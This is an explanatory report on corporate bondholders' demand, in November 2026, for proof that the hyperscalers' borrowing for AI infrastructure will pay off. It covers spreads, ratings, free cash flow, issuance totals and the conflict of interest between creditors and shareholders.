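# Bond investors' demand for proof that Big Tech's AI spending creates shareholder value, November 2026

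## What CNBC reported and what a bondholder is owed

Large technology companies pay for part of their artificial intelligence infrastructure by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. In November 2026 the business news channel CNBC reported that corporate bondholders were examining this AI debt more closely and demanding disciplined spending. Dan Taylor, deputy chief investment officer of the fund manager Man Group, described how investors were weighing where AI capital goes.

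The main borrowers are the hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers), chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Amazon's capital expenditure, or capex (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips), for example, exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion in the year to 30 September 2026, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This shortfall is called negative free cash flow, and a company must cover it by drawing on savings, selling shares or borrowing.

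Taylor's firm, Man Group, had already made related points. In October its chief market strategist, Hooper, wrote in a Man Group publication that the growing volume of AI debt was making investors more selective. Hooper expected any trouble to appear first at younger companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and lacks the varied revenues of Microsoft or Amazon. Other Man Group executives warned in Hedgeweek of "significant overreach", especially among borrowers with low credit ratings, and the firm's strategists had also complained that creditors share the risks of the boom but not its gains. Bond buyers do, however, benefit if borrowers come to believe they should pay more.

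### The month around the report

Investors had been uneasy about this debt for at least a year. Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) described an Oracle bond falling in November 2025. By July 2026, the rating agency S&P was warning that lenders were "growing leery of quickly rising leverage" (debt measured against yearly profit) at companies once known for dependable cash flow (Fortune, 2026). In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that buyers of highly rated bonds were cautious about AI-related companies but were bidding eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial firms.

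Share prices also fell sharply in November. On the 5th, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 index fell 4.4% to 7,353.73, the Nasdaq Composite 5.5% to 24,315 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 3.4% to 51,523.06. The VIX, which measures the share-price swings traders expect, rose almost 70% to 28.18, its highest close since late March. Semiconductor makers had the heaviest losses, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026), which also gives these figures. During the day's trading, Almazora (2026), in *Markets plunge*, noted that the Nasdaq was already in a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent high. On 20 November shares dropped sharply again and all three indexes were in correction, according to 刘 (2026), in *美科技巨头隐性债务风险令市场担忧*, a Xinhua analysis of Big Tech's less visible debts.

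The first fall is poor evidence that investors were turning against AI spending. Democrats had done well in the elections, and traders feared that they would restrict the building of data centers. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, gave the same explanation. A limit on construction hurts a company that sells chips, but it is less clearly bad for someone who already holds an Amazon bond, since a company that builds less also needs to borrow less. The days before 20 November are more relevant to the creditors' question. 刘 attributes the month's turbulence partly to the results of Alphabet and other companies, whose rising capex made investors doubt that the spending would produce commercial returns, and partly to uncertainty about regulation and hints from Federal Reserve officials that interest rates might stay high.

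S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative on 30 October, citing large uncertainties over capex and free cash flow, as 冀 reported. A negative outlook means a lower rating may follow. On 30 November Moody's forecast that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave would together spend more than $1 trillion on capex in 2027 and rely more on debt to do it, increasing the risk for the banks, private credit funds and other investors who fund them (界面新闻, *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移*, 2026). The same day, Brill (2026) raised the possibility in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit will determine how fast AI grows. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, and so is one of the investors whose willingness to lend is in question.

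### One bond from sale to repayment

Suppose a technology company sells a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000, which it promises to repay at the end, and a coupon of 5.4%, which means it promises $54 in interest each year. (American companies usually pay the coupon in two halves, but a single yearly payment keeps the example simple.) A buyer who pays $1,000 and holds the bond for all ten years will collect $540 in interest and get the $1,000 back. Neither amount rises if the company does well. The example is invented, but its coupon is close to the yield of around 5.4% that CTV News gave for the main index of investment-grade corporate bonds in 2026.

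A borrower's banks collect orders before they set the price, and strong demand lets the borrower pay a lower yield. When Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in February 2026, investors placed a record $129 billion of orders. That demand let Oracle sell at yields 0.05 to 0.15 of a percentage point below what its existing debt implied, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. More often, the borrower has to offer a yield slightly above what its existing debt implies, which traders call a new-issue concession.

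If the US government can borrow for ten years at 4.4%, the company in the example pays one percentage point more. That gap is the spread. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so the spread here is 100 basis points. It compensates the lender mostly for the chance that the company will not repay, and also for the difficulty of selling a corporate bond quickly. On a $1,000 bond, the spread brings in $10 a year. If creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, the holder loses $600, so the extra income covers expected losses only if the chance of default is no more than one in sixty each year.

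Now let a year pass, and let investors grow nervous. They want a spread of 200 basis points from this company, while the government's rate stays put. Nobody will pay $1,000 for a bond with a $54 coupon when the company's new bonds pay $64. The old bond's price therefore falls until a buyer at the lower price also earns 6.4% a year. With nine years left, that price solves

price = 54/1.064 + 54/1.064² + … + 1,054/1.064⁹,

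which comes to about $933. A holder who sells has lost $67, and one who keeps the bond to the end still collects every promised dollar. The rate of 6.4% is the bond's yield to maturity, which counts both the coupons and the $67 that the buyer gains at repayment. Janus Henderson's *Investment Outlook 2026* defines yield more simply, as the coupon divided by the current price; on that definition the bond yields 5.8%. Market reports normally mean yield to maturity.

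The same rise in yields lowers a bond's price more when the bond has longer to run. A new thirty-year bond with a 5.4% coupon would drop to about $868 if the required yield rose to 6.4%. This helps to explain the Oracle bond in Axios' report, a thirty-year issue that had lost roughly 8% since October 2025 and traded at 65 cents on the dollar. An 8% fall that ends at 65 must have begun near 71, so most of the 35-cent discount already existed in October. An old bond with a low coupon sells at a discount whenever interest rates in general have risen, even if the borrower is sound, so the low price is not by itself evidence that investors expect Oracle to default.

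The company still pays $54 on the bond it has already sold. Higher borrowing costs affect it only when it borrows again, when one extra percentage point on $25 billion of new bonds would add $250 million a year in interest. Companies that plan to borrow every few months therefore have more reason to care about their bonds' trading prices than companies that borrow once a decade.

*The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reported on 19 November that the highest-rated data-center bonds were yielding close to 7%, up from less than 5% at the start of the year. Yields move with government rates as well as with lenders' worries, so some of that rise may have nothing to do with AI. Spreads remove the effect of government rates. At the end of June 2026, technology companies rated triple-B paid a spread of 110 basis points, and industrial companies with the same rating paid 89, according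 to Janus Henderson. Investors thus charged the technology companies about a fifth of a percentage point more.

A second gauge comes from credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Five-year protection on Oracle cost 80 basis points a year in November 2025, or $80,000 to insure $10 million of debt. 刘 reports that by the autumn of 2026 the price had at one point reached nearly 300 basis points for Oracle and more than 1,100 for CoreWeave, and that pricing models used CoreWeave's price to derive a 64% chance of default within five years. Such models tend to give a higher probability of default than the sellers of protection themselves would, because the price includes a profit for bearing the risk.

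### Ratings and the order of payment

Few lenders work out the chance of default from nothing. They begin with the grades that Moody's, S&P and Fitch assign. S&P and Fitch run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs between; Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A and Baa, with numbers. Everything from BBB- or Baa3 upward is investment grade, and everything below is high yield, or junk. As Fortune (2026) explained in an article on Big Tech's borrowing that March, a lower rating usually goes with a higher probability of default and a higher yield to attract buyers. GlobalCapital listed these ratings in mid-2026, including SpaceX, which some analysts count among the hyperscalers:

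| Company | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Aa2 | AA+ | none listed |
| Amazon | A1 | AA | AA- |
| Meta | Aa3 | AA- | none listed |
| SpaceX | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB |
| Oracle | Baa2 | BBB- | BBB |

S&P had just lowered Oracle to BBB-, the last step above junk. Many insurers and bond funds are allowed to hold little or no junk debt, so one more downgrade can force them to sell Oracle's bonds. By contrast, S&P gives Alphabet the same rating as the US government.

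S&P treats the return on AI investment as critical to its ratings of the six largest hyperscalers, yet none of the six gives a figure for that return. Its analysts therefore lack the proof that creditors are asking for. Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, reports that S&P instead assumes the investments will work out and sets limits on how far each company's debts and similar commitments may grow relative to its profit.

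Ratings deal mainly with whether a company will pay. If it cannot, the law determines who gets what remains. Lenders with a claim on particular assets come first, up to the value of those assets. Ordinary bondholders, whose claim is on the company as a whole, come next. Shareholders get what is left, which in a bankruptcy is usually nothing. If a failed company has property worth $60 billion, $20 billion of secured loans and $80 billion of ordinary bonds, the secured lenders recover everything, assuming their collateral covers the loans. The bondholders divide the other $40 billion, or 50 cents on the dollar. A bondholder's position can also worsen after the purchase. Amazon has reportedly announced a financing arrangement of up to $80 billion with the hardware it buys as collateral, and in a bankruptcy that hardware would go first to the new lenders.

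While the company survives, the same ranking gives creditors and shareholders different interests. If the whole company is worth V and owes D, creditors together can receive at most D, and they receive less only if V falls below D. Shareholders own the residual, which is V minus D, or nothing if that is negative. The value of their claim has no upper limit.

For example, a company worth $150 billion that owes $100 billion might consider a large project with even odds of success. The company would be worth $300 billion if the project succeeded and $60 billion if it failed. The average is $180 billion, so the project would create $30 billion of value on average. The shareholders' stake would rise from $50 billion to an average of $100 billion, since they would own $200 billion after a success and nothing after a failure. The creditors' claim would fall from $100 billion to an average of $80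 billion, because they would recover only $60 billion after a failure. Of the shareholders' $50 billion average gain, $30 billion would come from the project and $20 billion from the creditors.

The example assumes a company with little equity and a lot of debt, which does not describe the strongest hyperscalers. Fortune judged in March that even a serious misuse of capital would not threaten the solvency of Alphabet or Microsoft. Oracle and the younger companies are less able to absorb such a mistake.

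### Why a creditor would ask about shareholder value

It is therefore strange for a lender to demand proof that AI spending creates shareholder value. If Meta's shares double, its bonds still pay only the coupon and the face value. A project can also enrich shareholders at the lenders' expense, as in the sums above. Greg Peters, who helps run bond investing at the asset manager PGIM, called the bargain in technology bonds very one-sided (Jones, 2026, *‘The bond market is knowingly financing a bunch of losers’*). One might expect a lender who shares that view to ask for a higher yield or less borrowing, and to leave shareholders to judge the returns.

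Yet the asset manager Vontobel observed in *AI* that while shareholders were still happy to pay for the possible gains, bondholders increasingly wanted to know when and how the returns would arrive, and what would happen to leverage in the meantime.

One possible reason is that shareholders absorb losses before lenders do. J.P. Morgan Asset Management measures this protection with the ratio of net debt (debt minus cash) to enterprise value (roughly net debt plus the market value of the shares). At a ratio of 10%, the business could lose 90% of its value before it was worth less than its net debt. Another possible reason is that a company that has lost its shareholders' confidence may be unable to sell new shares or find new lenders when old bonds fall due. Lenders may also treat returns as a sign of sound management, because executives who can show what each data center earns are more likely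 to stop building when earnings disappoint, and bondholders can't vote to make them stop.

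## How Big Tech came to borrow for AI

Between 2020 and 2024, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year. In 2025 they sold $121 billion, according to *Tech issues* (2026), a note from the British asset manager M&G. Until then they had paid for most of their expansion with cash from their businesses. All of them except Oracle belong to the "Magnificent 7", a group named by the Bank of America strategist Michael Hartnett. He thinks investors bought the group's shares partly because they distrusted governments' finances and preferred companies that held plenty of cash and spent little of it, according to Pringle's *Michael Hartnett says Mag7 exposed to bond market due to AI investment* (2026).

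The large bond sales began in autumn 2025. In September, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds to pay for leased infrastructure, such as a data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. In October, Meta arranged $27 billion of private debt for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, then sold $30 billion of bonds, the biggest corporate bond sale since 2023. Alphabet followed in early November with $17.5 billion in the United States and $7.5 billion in Europe. These figures come from The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market*. The American part of the three bond sales totals $65.5 billion, more than half of what the five companies sold in all of 2025.

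The hyperscalers had plenty of money at the time. JPMorgan estimated that they held about $350 billion in cash and liquid investments and would take in roughly $725 billion from their operations in 2026. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a little over $400 billion on data centers that year. In March 2026 M&G could still explain the borrowing as a choice, because debt was cheap, bond buyers were eager, and a company that borrowed could keep paying its shareholders. That was a fair account of 2025, but capital spending then grew much faster than planned.

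### Cash in and cash out

Operating cash flow is the money a business collects from customers, less what it pays to suppliers, staff and tax authorities. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. A company can report a large profit and still have negative free cash flow, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its years of use as depreciation, while the company has to pay the builder and the chip maker now.

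Alphabet's results for the three months to 30 September 2026 show how this works. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main items. The company made a net profit of $26.5 billion. Depreciation of $8.4 billion, share-based pay of $8.6 billion and investment losses of $9.0 billion reduced that profit but took no cash out of the company that quarter, so they are added back to calculate operating cash flow. The $17.4 billion that Alphabet tied up in inventory, customers' unpaid bills, tax payments and the like is then subtracted. Other items add about $7.2 billion, bringing operating cash flow to $42.3 billion. Capex was $51.4 billion, which exceeded operating cash flow by $9.1 billion.

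Part of that gap may close by itself, because Alphabet should recover some of the $17.4 billion when customers pay and inventory sells. Without the $17.4 billion, the quarter's cash would have covered capex with about $8 billion to spare. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months; Alphabet now sells its own AI chips as complete systems. But one good quarter of collecting bills would not offset the growth in capex, which has risen every quarter since the third quarter of 2025, when it was $24.0 billion. Alphabet's plan for 2026 implies another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year.

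The next table shows the same calculation for three companies, in billions of dollars. Amazon's capex figures, Meta's operating cash flow and Alphabet's twelve-month operating cash flow come from subtraction.

| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
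| Alphabet, year to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Amazon has the largest shortfall, though its business is bringing in more cash than ever. Its operating cash flow rose 45% between 2024 and the year to September 2026, while its capex rose 171% (Amazon, February 2026; Amazon, October 2026).

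Amazon's own release gives $42.4 billion as its cash shortfall over twelve months, though some accounts also give that figure as its operating cash flow for the third quarter alone. The other numbers in the release support the twelve-month shortfall. A year earlier, operating cash flow was $130.7 billion and free cash flow was $14.8 billion, so capex was $115.9 billion. Amazon reports that capex then rose by $94.8 billion, which brings it to $210.7 billion, or $42.4 billion more than the latest operating cash flow of $168.3 billion.

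Meta's gap is much smaller. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) puts Meta's third-quarter capex at $34.91 billion, and EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) puts its free cash flow at minus $2.12 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, blames legal settlements worth billions of dollars as well as AI spending. If Meta paid the settlements within the quarter, they could account for the whole shortfall.

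Microsoft still covers its spending, with positive free cash flow in the same three months. Its capex was $45.2 billion, counting finance leases (long leases that work much like buying on instalments). That was 30% higher than a year before but about $5 billion below analysts' forecasts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide between Microsoft and rivals that must raise money in the capital markets.

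Oracle already had about $96 billion of long-term debt in November 2025, according to The Irish Times, after a series of deals to lease computing power to OpenAI. Concern about its balance sheet has since led Oracle to issue new shares in place of some planned borrowing, M&G noted.

The spending plans for 2026 show how far the companies have moved from the position JPMorgan described. Amazon raised its plan in July from $200 billion to $220 billion, against $128 billion spent in 2025, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported. Rijo's figures imply between $195 billion and $205 billion for Alphabet, and Meta expects $135 billion to $145 billion. Microsoft had guided to $175 billion, apparently for the financial year that began in July. The four plans add up to between $725 billion and $745 billion. A year earlier JPMorgan had expected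 all the hyperscalers' operations to bring in about $725 billion in 2026, so the large surplus that those forecasts implied has gone, unless the companies earn much more than the bank expected. (The comparison is rough, since the plans cover more than data centers. Amazon's includes robots and satellites.)

### The bond sales of 2026

Amazon has sold $63 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 and the equivalent of about $36 billion in other currencies, by Brill's count at the end of November. Alphabet has sold $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies. Meta and Oracle have sold $25 billion each, and Microsoft has sold none. The total is $158 billion in dollars and $229 billion across all currencies.

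Almost a third of the money came from outside the dollar market. A company that has already sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds in that market can find new buyers by borrowing in euros or pounds, and M&G said the hyperscalers know they cannot flood the market. Amazon raised €14.5 billion in March, returned to the dollar market in July for up to $25 billion and sold its first sterling bonds in September. In February, Alphabet offered £1 billion of hundred-year bonds and received orders for almost ten times that amount. M&G wondered whether AI exuberance was spreading to bonds. It recalled that Motorola, then a leading technology company, sold a hundred-year bond in 1997. The bond never defaulted, but Motorola's main business collapsed, and the company no longer exists in the form that investors thought they were lending to.

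The busiest stretch came straight after the third-quarter results. On Monday 2 November Alphabet offered €6 billion of bonds, about $6.7 billion at the exchange rate in Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). The seven bonds drew orders of more than €17 billion, according to *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026). Alphabet had already sold €9 billion in May, so the new sale took its total for the year to €15 billion. That broke the record for corporate euro borrowing in a calendar year, which Amazon had set in March.

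Two days later, Meta began its first euro bond sale alongside a dollar bond sale, according to Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026). Meta had been considering borrowing at least $20 billion across the two currencies, according to 金融界's *Alphabet申请发行最多60亿欧元票据，Meta考虑发债至少200亿美元* (2026), a machine-written market summary. The euro bonds drew a record volume of orders, although Ehsan (2026) found in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* that lenders charged Meta more than Alphabet.

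金融界 reported that Meta had also raised $25 billion from ordinary shares and $12.5 billion from preferred shares in the week before the bond sale, and that it planned to sell up to $60 billion more in shares over time. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter and bought none back. Bondholders should welcome these share sales, because shareholders absorb losses first.

Alphabet and Meta both raised far more than their latest shortfall. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from new shares and the $28.7 billion of notes it sold in the third quarter, against a shortfall of $9.1 billion. Meta's share sales alone raised almost eighteen times its third-quarter shortfall. Much of this money is presumably for data centers that the companies have yet to pay for, so a quarter's free cash flow is a poor guide to how much they will borrow in that quarter.

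### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for Big Tech's AI borrowing range from under $200 billion to more than $1 trillion, mainly because they count different things. Some cover only dollar bonds, some cover bonds in every currency, and some add loans or even new shares. The list of companies also varies. S&P's figures, reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cover the usual five plus SpaceX. Some totals, such as the $350 billion in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026), measure debt outstanding, which includes bonds sold years ago. *Obligacje Big Tech. Ponad 370 mld USD i rekord w USA* (Ujazdowski, 2026) gives a total of more than $370 billion in bonds for the five companies.

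| Total | Companies | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $158 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | Dollar bonds sold in 2026 | Brill |
| $229 billion | The same four | Bonds sold in 2026, all currencies | Brill |
| Nearly $300 billion | Six, with SpaceX | Bonds sold, January to September 2026 | Yicai |
| Over $370 billion | Five | Bonds sold, perhaps since early 2025 | Ujazdowski |
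| Over $400 billion | Six, with SpaceX | Debt and new shares, to the end of August 2026 | Yicai |
| $350 billion | Five | Debt outstanding in July 2026 | Dina |
| $1.2 trillion | All highly rated borrowers tied to AI | Debt outstanding in October 2025 | M&G |

Even the totals for bonds alone are hard to reconcile. S&P's nine-month figure is some $70 billion higher than Brill's for almost eleven months. SpaceX may explain part of the difference. Brill also leaves out borrowing by the separate legal entities that companies set up for particular projects, and may have missed one of Meta's sales. According to 金融界, the November sale was to be Meta's first large one in six months, so there must have been another in the spring. $25 billion looks low for the two combined.

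Ujazdowski's total would fit a longer period, since the $121 billion that the five companies sold in 2025 and Brill's $229 billion for 2026 add up to $350 billion. Ujazdowski's total also includes Microsoft, which sold nothing in 2026, according to Brill.

Dina and Brill must also define debt differently. According to Dina, the five companies had doubled their debt to $350 billion by July, an increase of about $175 billion. According to Brill, hyperscaler debt rose by $365 billion between the end of 2024 and November 2026. Four months of bond sales can hardly explain the $190 billion difference. Brill's count by company is the most useful measure of how much new debt investors have had to absorb, but it is probably too low.

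### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasters agree that capex will rise again. In late September Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, expected the hyperscalers' AI spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, Pringle reported. S&P estimates $1.3 trillion for its six companies, almost three times what they spent in 2025, Yicai reported on 5 November. On 30 November Moody's forecast more than $1 trillion, but its total included CoreWeave and not SpaceX. The companies have been less specific. On Amazon's earnings call of 29 October, managers said only that capex would increase significantly from 2026's $220 billion. The market generally expects more than $300 billion, according to Yicai.

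S&P expects the large cloud companies to sell more than $400 billion of bonds in 2026. Brill wrote on 30 November that the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow would bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If so, their need to borrow could start to decline in 2028. Hartnett spoke in September as if the companies were already $200 billion short, but the third-quarter results fit Brill's timing better. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the past year, but Alphabet's was still positive over the same period, and Microsoft's was positive in the latest quarter.

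A combined shortfall of $200 billion could require much more than that in borrowing. If Microsoft had $50 billion left over, the other companies would be short by $250 billion, and Microsoft's surplus would not pay their bills. They must also replace old bonds as these fall due. Selling shares would reduce the amount they need to borrow. Brill's forecast also assumes that capex will grow more slowly after 2027 while EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) grows by 30% a year until 2029, which would more than double it in three years. Spending could exceed the forecast, as it has before. In November 2025, four companies' data-center spending in 2026 was forecast at a little over $400 billion, and their capex plans now exceed that by more than $300 billion. A miss of the same size in 2027 would more than double Brill's shortfall, unless the cash coming in also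 rose.

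## The case that bondholders are paid too little for the risk

In an outlook for the second half of 2026, strategists at Man Group wrote that investors who buy the publicly traded debt of AI companies face an "uncomfortable asymmetry". These investors may lose money if a data center opens late or a project fails, but they get only their coupons and principal even if the boom goes as well as its supporters expect. The strategists thought the market was mispricing this risk. They compared it to a coiling spring and said that more enthusiasm now would lead to a more violent correction later.

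The asymmetry applies to every ordinary corporate bond, so it doesn't prove that these bonds are mispriced. A critic has to show that the spread is too small for the risk.

In August 2026, analysts at the investment firm Andromeda Capital Management wrote that historically tight spreads left buyers of AI debt with "almost no upside and plenty of downside", according to Rimmer in *It's the worst time in years to invest in AI credit markets*. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* makes a similar point about credit in general, that spreads near historic lows offer little protection when a surge of new bonds is coming.

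By September, however, hyperscalers' spreads were wider than most investment-grade spreads, which were still historically tight, according to John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Some of these companies' new bonds, rated AA or A, traded at levels typical of bonds rated BBB or even BB. Critics of hyperscaler bonds must now argue that spreads are still too small even after widening.

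Some of Andromeda's evidence also concerns a different group of borrowers, software companies. Its analysts found that more than a quarter of software loans were in distress. Technology companies make up 40% of private credit (loans from funds rather than banks or the bond market). Many software companies will suffer if AI does well, because customers may stop needing their products. A lender who holds both software loans and data-center debt could therefore lose money on one of them whether AI succeeds or fails.

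Man Group's executives relied more on the volume of borrowing. They cited Morgan Stanley's estimates of about $400 billion of investment-grade bonds and $65 billion of high-yield debt for AI and large data centers, Hedgeweek reported. Together these would be nearly a fifth of all new bonds. Internet and technology companies' borrowing peaked at about $85 billion in 2001 and averaged 14.5% of the total over 2000 and 2001. Shares are the fairer comparison because the whole bond market has grown. By that measure, the present boom is about a third larger than the last one, although it is about five times as large in dollars.

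### When shareholders can gain from a bad project

Once a company has borrowed, a worthwhile project can enrich shareholders partly at lenders' expense, as in the earlier example of the company with $100 billion of debt. Shareholders may also have no reason to object to a project that loses money.

Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and debts of 40. Its managers abandon a safe plan that would keep the assets at 100 and choose a gamble that is equally likely to leave the assets worth 160 or 20.

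| Outcome | Assets | Bondholders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Gamble succeeds | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Gamble fails | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The gamble loses 10 on average, and the bondholders bear the whole loss. If success paid 162 instead of 160, the shareholders would gain from the gamble, with an average of 61, even though the project would still lose 9 on average.

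The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the theory behind this in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) and pointed out that lenders who foresee the danger will charge for it. In the example, ignoring ordinary interest, bondholders who expect the gamble will lend 40 only if promised 60, because equal chances of 60 and 20 average 40. The shareholders then bear the loss, since they expect 50 from the gamble, 10 less than they would have had by borrowing cheaply and following the safe plan.

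Shareholders would gain by promising to be careful, but only if the lenders believed them. Once the company owes 60, the safe plan leaves shareholders 40 and the gamble offers them 50, so the higher price of borrowing makes the gamble more tempting. A binding limit on what the managers may do would be worth up to 10 to the shareholders. In these terms, Man Group is complaining that lenders have accepted the safe plan's price from companies that are free to gamble.

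Shareholders' and bondholders' interests conflict only if the company owes more than it would be worth after the gamble failed. With debts of 10, the same gamble would leave the bondholders with 10 whether it succeeded or failed. The shareholders' average payoff would fall from 90 to 80, so they would have good reason to stop it. Alphabet and Microsoft owe far less than they would be worth after a failure, but Man Group's executives were most critical of high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies, where many borrowers have negative free cash flow.

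A company that owes little today can owe much more before a thirty-year bond falls due. Stephen Snowden, who runs bond investing at the British fund manager Artemis, thinks many of the hyperscalers with AA ratings may lose them within a few years as their capex, leases and borrowing grow. Snowden (2026), in *Artemis's Snowden*, also complained that nobody had yet published a full account of what the companies owe for chips and leases. Vontobel's *Credit at a crossroads*, however, argues that companies with so much still to borrow have every incentive to protect their ratings. That incentive should protect bondholders while a company expects to keep selling bonds. It would be weakest after a slump in AI, when the company had stopped building and lenders most needed protection.

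### How much widening the spread can absorb

A wider spread lowers a bond's price even if the borrower never defaults. A bond's duration, as used here, is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. The ten-year bond in the earlier example had a duration of about 7 when it had nine years left, so a rise of one percentage point should have cost its holder about $70. The exact loss was $67, because duration slightly overstates large losses.

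Triple-B industrial companies paid a spread of 89 basis points in June. If the spread on a bond with a duration of 8 widens from that level by 50 basis points and government yields don't move, the bond's price falls by 8 × 0.5%, or 4%. The holder earns 0.89% a year for taking the risk, so the loss equals about four and a half years of that extra yield.

Dividing the spread by the duration gives the break-even point, here 89 / 8, or about 11 basis points. If the spread widens by more than that in a year, the holder would have done better in government bonds. The next table repeats the calculation for other durations. The durations for the index and for hyperscaler bonds come from Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*.

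| Bonds | Duration (years) | Loss if the spread widens by 50 basis points | Years of an 89-point spread lost | Break-even widening in a year (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg US Corporate Index | 6.4 | 3.2% | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| The example | 8.0 | 4.0% | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| Hyperscalers' bonds | 8.4 | 4.2% | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| New thirty-year bond with a 5.4% coupon | 14.7 | 7.3% | 8.3 | 6.1 |

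The last row is too harsh, since a thirty-year bond normally pays a wider spread than a ten-year one. The row still helps explain why some managers buy a hyperscaler's medium-term bonds but avoid its longest ones. MacKay Shields, a bond manager owned by the insurer New York Life, holds less of the longest hyperscaler debt than its benchmark does and prefers intermediate maturities, according to an interview published by New York Life Investments.

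By the same arithmetic, a bondholder's potential gains are limited. If the spread on the example bond narrowed from 89 basis points to 60, the price would rise by only 2.3%. Even if the spread fell to zero, meaning investors trusted the company as much as the government, the price would rise by about 7%.

Oracle's bonds showed how quickly such a loss can happen. Its $18 billion sale in September 2025 drew about $90 billion of orders. News then broke of another financing, reportedly $38 billion, for data centers that Oracle would lease. Vontobel reported that before the end of the year Oracle's spreads were 30 to 40 basis points wider than at the sale, with the ten-year bond's spread at about 135 basis points. Widening of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 2% to 3%, which equals two to three years of the original spread. Oracle hadn't missed a payment, and investors knew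 when they bought the bonds that it was spending heavily.

The dot-com years offer a longer comparison. Spreads on technology, media and telecom companies widened by about 41 basis points between the end of 1998 and December 2001, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Rathbones' Jones*. With a duration of 8, that would have cost a holder about 3.3% of the price. Three years of an 89-point spread would have brought in 2.7%. Such a holder would have ended slightly behind government bonds, a poor result but hardly a catastrophe. (The period ends before the telecom company WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, so these figures miss the worst of the losses.)

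On the earlier assumption about recoveries, the spread of 89 basis points still covers a default rate of about 1.5% a year, and companies with AA ratings have historically defaulted far less often than that. A holder who keeps the bond until repayment also gets the 4% back. The critics' case is therefore strongest for investors who may have to sell early and for those who could have waited and bought the same payments for less.

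### Why some managers are waiting

Waiting makes sense only if spreads are likely to widen further. Snowden agrees that Alphabet and Microsoft are great companies but owns neither's bonds. The four largest hyperscalers have committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI-related spending over the coming years. Even if they borrow only part of it, Snowden expects the volume of new bonds to make the whole AI sector lag the market, and says that "owning the best credit in an underperforming sector still means underperforming". If spreads narrowed instead, the companies might bring forward planned bond sales, which would limit bondholders' gains.

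Queen reached a similar conclusion by considering the borrowers' incentives. If executives believe that AI will return 30%, 40% or 50% on their investment, an extra half or full percentage point of interest will hardly deter them from borrowing. They will keep selling bonds as yields rise, so an investor who finds today's bonds attractive can expect a better deal later.

The two arguments seem to conflict, because a company that ignores a 50-basis-point rise in its borrowing costs should also ignore a fall of the same size, and so would not issue more bonds when spreads narrow. They can both be true if the companies' building plans determine how much they borrow and market conditions determine when. That is plausible, but Snowden's point would then apply over months rather than years.

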